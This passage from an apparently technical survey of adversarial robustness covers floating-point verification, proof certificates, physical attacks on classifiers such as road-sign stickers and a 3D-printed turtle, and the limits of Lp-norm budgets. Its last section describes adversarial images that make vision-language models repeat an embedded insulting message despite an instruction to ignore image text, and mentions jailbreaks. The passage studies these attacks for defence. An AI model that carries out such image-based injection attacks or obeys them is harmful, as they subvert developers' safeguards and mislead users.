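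SoundnessBench can reveal bugs in a verifier but cannot show that the verifier has none. A bug may appear only with a layer type that the benchmark lacks, or only in a search much longer than the benchmark's instances require.

### Verifying the program itself

A more direct way to handle the rounding problem is to verify the program that runs the network. Software verifiers already do this for ordinary C programs, applying the exact rules of floating-point arithmetic to search for an input that violates a stated condition.

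Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 small C programs that range from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each program has a known correct answer. For some of the small functions, the researchers found it by brute force, which is practical because a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values.

One program checks SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of smooth curves that take longer to compute. Over the real numbers SoftSign always rises with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes falls. At x = 15 it gives exactly 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286 the denominator should be 16.00000286, but 32-bit values are spaced further apart above 16, so it rounds to 16.00000381. The quotient then rounds to 0.93749994, which is lower than the value at x = 15. A verifier that assumes real arithmetic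 would report as proved that SoftSign always rises.

The software verifiers did poorly. On average they gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. One reason is that the exact results of functions such as tanh in C's mathematical library depend on the implementation. Manino and colleagues therefore supplied explicit code for these functions, but this hardly improved the results.

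These verifiers improve when suitable tests are available. Most did much better in 2024 than in 2023, after the release of an earlier version of the benchmark. But for now, a developer has to choose between a proof about an idealised network with millions of parameters and an unreliable check of the real code for a very small network.

### Proofs that another program can check

If a verifier records the steps behind an "unsat" answer as a proof, a simpler program can check that proof, and users don't have to trust the verifier. Without the proof, the answer gives others nothing to check. In 2022, Omri Isac and colleagues added proof production to the verifier Marabou.

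Their method relies on Farkas' lemma, which says that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, you can multiply each by some non-negative number and add them up to get an obvious contradiction. A verifier splits a network into cases, each of which is a set of linear inequalities, and the multipliers are a short certificate that a case contains no counterexample.

For the two-input network at ε = 1, a counterexample needs h1 + h2 ≥ 2.5. The three cases from the branch-and-bound proof have these certificates:

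| Case | Inequalities, with multipliers in brackets | Their sum |
|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | h2 ≥ 2.5 (1), h2 ≤ 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 1 (1), x1 ≤ 1 (0.5), x2 ≥ −1 (0.5) | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5 (1), x1 ≤ 1 (1), x2 ≤ 1 (1) | 2.5 ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 2x1 ≥ 2.5 (1), x1 ≤ 1 (2) | 2.5 ≤ 2 |

A checker confirms that no multiplier is negative, that each sum gives a contradiction and that the cases cover the whole square. It must also check the separate certificates for the neuron ranges used to derive the linear bounds. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits or found the multipliers, so a bug in that code can make the verifier fail but cannot make the checker accept a false proof.

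The checker could itself contain errors, and Marabou's original one was written in C++ and used floating-point numbers. Remi Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. The new checker calculates with exact fractions, and they used the theorem prover to prove that it accepts only valid certificates.

This assurance has several drawbacks. Computing with exact fractions is slower than with floating-point numbers, and a certificate grows with the number of cases. A certificate for a search as long as β-CROWN's on one small CIFAR-10 network could need hundreds of thousands of sets of multipliers. The certificate must also cover every shortcut the verifier uses. In 2025, Yizhak Elboher and colleagues pointed out that proof-producing verifiers did not support abstraction, which helps other verifiers handle larger networks by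 simplifying them. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

An exact certificate doesn't remove the rounding problem either, because it applies to the network as a function of real numbers. The certificates in the table would remain valid for the version of the two-input network with the added constant C, but a computer running that version in 32-bit arithmetic would still misclassify (1, 0).

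## What Lp-norm results say about deployed systems

Results under an Lp budget concern limited changes to a network's numerical input. In a deployed system, that input comes from a camera, a sensor or an uploaded file. An attacker may be able to change it by far more than the budget allows, or may have no control over individual pixels.

### Printed photographs, road signs and a turtle

An attacker who can't edit the image file has to change what is in front of the camera. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether small changes to an image still fool a classifier after the image is printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs within L∞ budgets of 2 to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped out each picture automatically. Inception v3 then classified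 the crops. Each row of the table uses a different random set of 102 images.

| Attack and L∞ budget | Accuracy on altered files | On photos of altered prints | On photos of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Iterated gradient sign, 16/255 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class, 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |
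| Fast gradient sign, 2/255 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class, 2/255 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 71.6% |

The attack that was most effective on digital images was the least effective after they were printed and photographed, probably because it relied on fine patterns that the printer and camera blurred. None of these attacks took printing into account. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images and the same range of perturbation budgets. Ordinary attacks failed after printing, but attacks that used the classifier's outputs on printed and photographed images often reduced accuracy to zero.

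Both experiments applied the perturbation limit to the image file, not to the photograph of the printed image. Printing and photographing change even an unperturbed image, so a robustness proof for the file would not cover the photograph.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, altered road signs. An attacker can't control a sign's background or the distance from which a car sees it. They therefore used a mask M to keep the change δ on the sign, and averaged the loss over many real and simulated views:

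minimise λ‖M · δ‖ₚ + printing error + average loss(view of the altered sign, target label).

"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" reports attempts to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit of 45. The classifier recognised 17 kinds of US road sign with 91% accuracy. In the lab, the researchers photographed altered signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle. A poster of an altered sign succeeded in all 15, as did a set of black and white stickers on a real sign. Stickers shaped like graffiti succeeded in ten. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth video frame. The poster fooled the classifier in every frame tested, and the black and white stickers did so in 84.8%.

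Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With semi-random crops, their stickers produced the target label about 70% of the time. A car must also detect a sign before classifying it, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) disputes that the attack would work at the detection stage. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version did fool a detector.

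In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that fooled a classifier from almost any side. They had optimised its surface colours over many simulated viewpoints, lighting conditions and printing errors. In 100 photographs, Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and labelled it correctly twice. In 100 photographs of a baseball meant to pass as an espresso, it gave the label espresso 59 times, another wrong label 31 times and the correct label 10 times.

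Only the printed photographs stayed within a fixed Lp limit. The road-sign and turtle attacks used a norm as a penalty, which discourages large changes but sets no limit on them. A network's robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore gives little indication of how well it would classify the altered sign or turtle.

### Equal distances, unequal changes

If a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image is black (0) in its left half and white (1) in its right half, shifting it one pixel to the right turns one white column black, so 32 pixels change by 1 each. The shift has an L0 size of 32, an L2 size of 5.66 and an L∞ size of 1, yet few people would notice it.

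A white bar four pixels wide and eight high, painted in the middle of the black half of the unshifted picture, also changes 32 pixels by 1. It is therefore the same size as the shift in all three norms, but anyone would see it. Raising the budget doesn't help, because an L∞ budget of 1 allows every possible image.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting most images by one pixel is a large change in any Lp norm. Robustness to whole-pixel shifts is still easy to check without a verifier, because shifts of up to three pixels in each direction produce only 49 images, and the network can be run on all of them.

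### What attackers change

Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make unnoticeable changes, and found no convincing case. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch, with no original to stay close to. A thief can show anything to a stolen phone's face recognition system. Knocking over the stop sign would work every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

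An attacker who will accept any error can submit unaltered images until the network gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. On CIFAR-10, this would take about 21 images on average against an ordinary network with 95.2% clean accuracy, and 16 against the leading adversarially trained network. It would take only two or three against the provably robust network with 35.49% certified accuracy at 8/255, because that network misclassifies 43% of unaltered images.

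Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which keeps 88.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 0.3. They changed only background pixels at least three pixels from the digit's strokes, but allowed changes of any size. Accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits stayed legible. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries.

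Larger models resist unbounded changes to images better, even without adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 image models against masks, pasted objects, corruptions and style changes of any size. In their fitted trend, the average attack success rate falls from 36% for models trained on 1.2 million images to 23% for those trained on 22 billion. Part of that fall is due to model size, since the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, still had an attack success rate of 10.3%.

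In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues examined what attackers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and, according to Apruzzese's slides, found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also used data from a security company's deployed phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples. Apruzzese and colleagues studied 100 evasive pages and found simple tricks, such as blurred or cropped company logos.

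This is good evidence that simple methods are common, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The database contains only incidents that someone noticed and reported, and one company's phishing data may not be typical.

Attacks on deployed systems also depend on the attacker's access to the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders can't obtain the gradients of a network intrusion detector and that such systems are not built for them to query. It describes changes made without any knowledge of the model as more practical. But attackers can still search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, much as Square Attack does.

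### The case for a minimal test

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 critique, disagreed with part of it in the paper itself. He argued that security depends less on how many errors a network makes than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He would choose between networks by estimating how often attacks will occur.

The CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues show how this works. The ordinary network has 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% under PGD, while the adversarially trained one has 87.3% and 45.8%. If a share q of all inputs comes from an attacker using PGD, the adversarially trained network makes fewer mistakes overall when

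42.3q > 7.9(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 16%. This assumes that all mistakes cost the same, which is rarely true of a security system.

Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow and his co-authors meant the Lp problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder problems. So far, defences mostly haven't carried over, because the best ones train directly on the Lp objective and protect against little else.

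A better defence of the Lp ball is that it is a minimal test. Suppose an attacker may upload any image that preserves the original's content. If no change within 8/255 alters the content, the attacker can use any image in the ball, so the network's accuracy against the attacker can't exceed its robust accuracy. For the leading CIFAR-10 network, that limit is 73.71%, or 79.49% excluding altered images that people could no longer label correctly. A network that fails the test can't be robust to an attacker who can make larger changes as well, though a network that passes may still be vulnerable to those changes.

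The argument applies only if the attacker can change every pixel. Someone with a few stickers can't produce most of the changes in the Lp ball, so a network could fail the Lp test and still withstand a sticker attack. The test is therefore more relevant to uploaded files than to cameras on cars.

The Lp ball also has an exact definition, so two research groups can agree on whether an adversarial example counts, and a verifier can attempt a proof. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether an altered photo still clearly shows the same person. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a reason to study the problem apart from security: a classifier that outperforms people on ordinary images but fails when those images are changed slightly must be making decisions very differently from people.

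### Proofs for aircraft certification

Regulators also need properties they can state exactly, and Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certification in safety-critical uses. The networks for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system were an early test case. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a study that applied formal methods to a network for aircraft maintenance. The network estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from a series of condition indicators (measurements that track wear).

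The study turned engineering requirements into properties that a verifier can check. One kind, a robustness property much like those for images, limits how much a small, bounded change in the indicators may shift the estimate. Another, monotonicity, requires that the estimated life never rise as an indicator shows more wear. Verifiers could prove such properties for regions around particular inputs.

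Neither property requires the estimate to be accurate. A network that predicted 500 hours for every component would satisfy both. The proofs also leave out faulty sensors, kinds of wear missing from the training data, and errors introduced when engineers convert the network into code for aircraft hardware. Testing and conventional engineering have to cover these.

In its March 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable. It treats formal methods as one possible way to do so and does not require a proof.

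### Images given to language models

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and answer in text. The image enters as pixel values, so an L∞ budget applies to it as it does for an image classifier. But the attacker can aim for any sentence as the output, instead of one label from a list.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, an open model that passes images through an encoder to a language model. The first had no adversarial training. The second, FARE, has an encoder fine-tuned on adversarial examples at 2/255. The third, Delta2, was trained on adversarial examples at 8/255, both from the start of encoder training and while the whole model was learning to follow instructions about images. The table gives their scores on two question-answering tests under L∞ attack.

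| Model | Adversarial training | General questions (VQAv2) | Questions about text in images (TextVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE | encoder, 2/255 | 23.0% | 9.1% |
| Delta2 | encoder and instruction training, 8/255 | 61.0% | 32.4% |

Adversarial training of the encoder evidently helps, and the more extensive version helps much more. Attacks on Delta2 can still succeed. In one test, PGD got the model to describe a football as a cube by making the ball look like one. The same attack on the undefended model added only noise and left the ball round.

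Telling a model to resist an attack works only if the model can still follow instructions under attack. McDonald and colleagues put an insulting message in an image and used PGD at 16/255 to make the model repeat it. They then added an instruction to ignore any text in the image. The undefended model still repeated the message within 300 steps, and the instruction made almost no difference to FARE. With Delta2, the instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, which means the model was much less likely to repeat the message. Each result is an average of only two runs.

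Longer reasoning has a similar limitation. Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested the reasoning model o1-v on adversarial images that other researchers had made to fool Google's Bard chatbot, with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time, and 39% when the model used the most computation tested. McDonald and colleagues later found that extra reasoning improved the robustness of another reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, substantially more after they gave it an adversarially fine-tuned encoder. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates may not apply to models in use in late 2026.

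Most attacks on language models lack the exact budget that pixel attacks have. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando et al., 2026) argues that this makes robustness harder to define, achieve and evaluate. A general-purpose model has no single well-defined task to secure. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer tried to prevent, can be any text of any length, and someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Two evaluators may therefore disagree about whether the same attack succeeded, which can hardly happen under an Lp budget.
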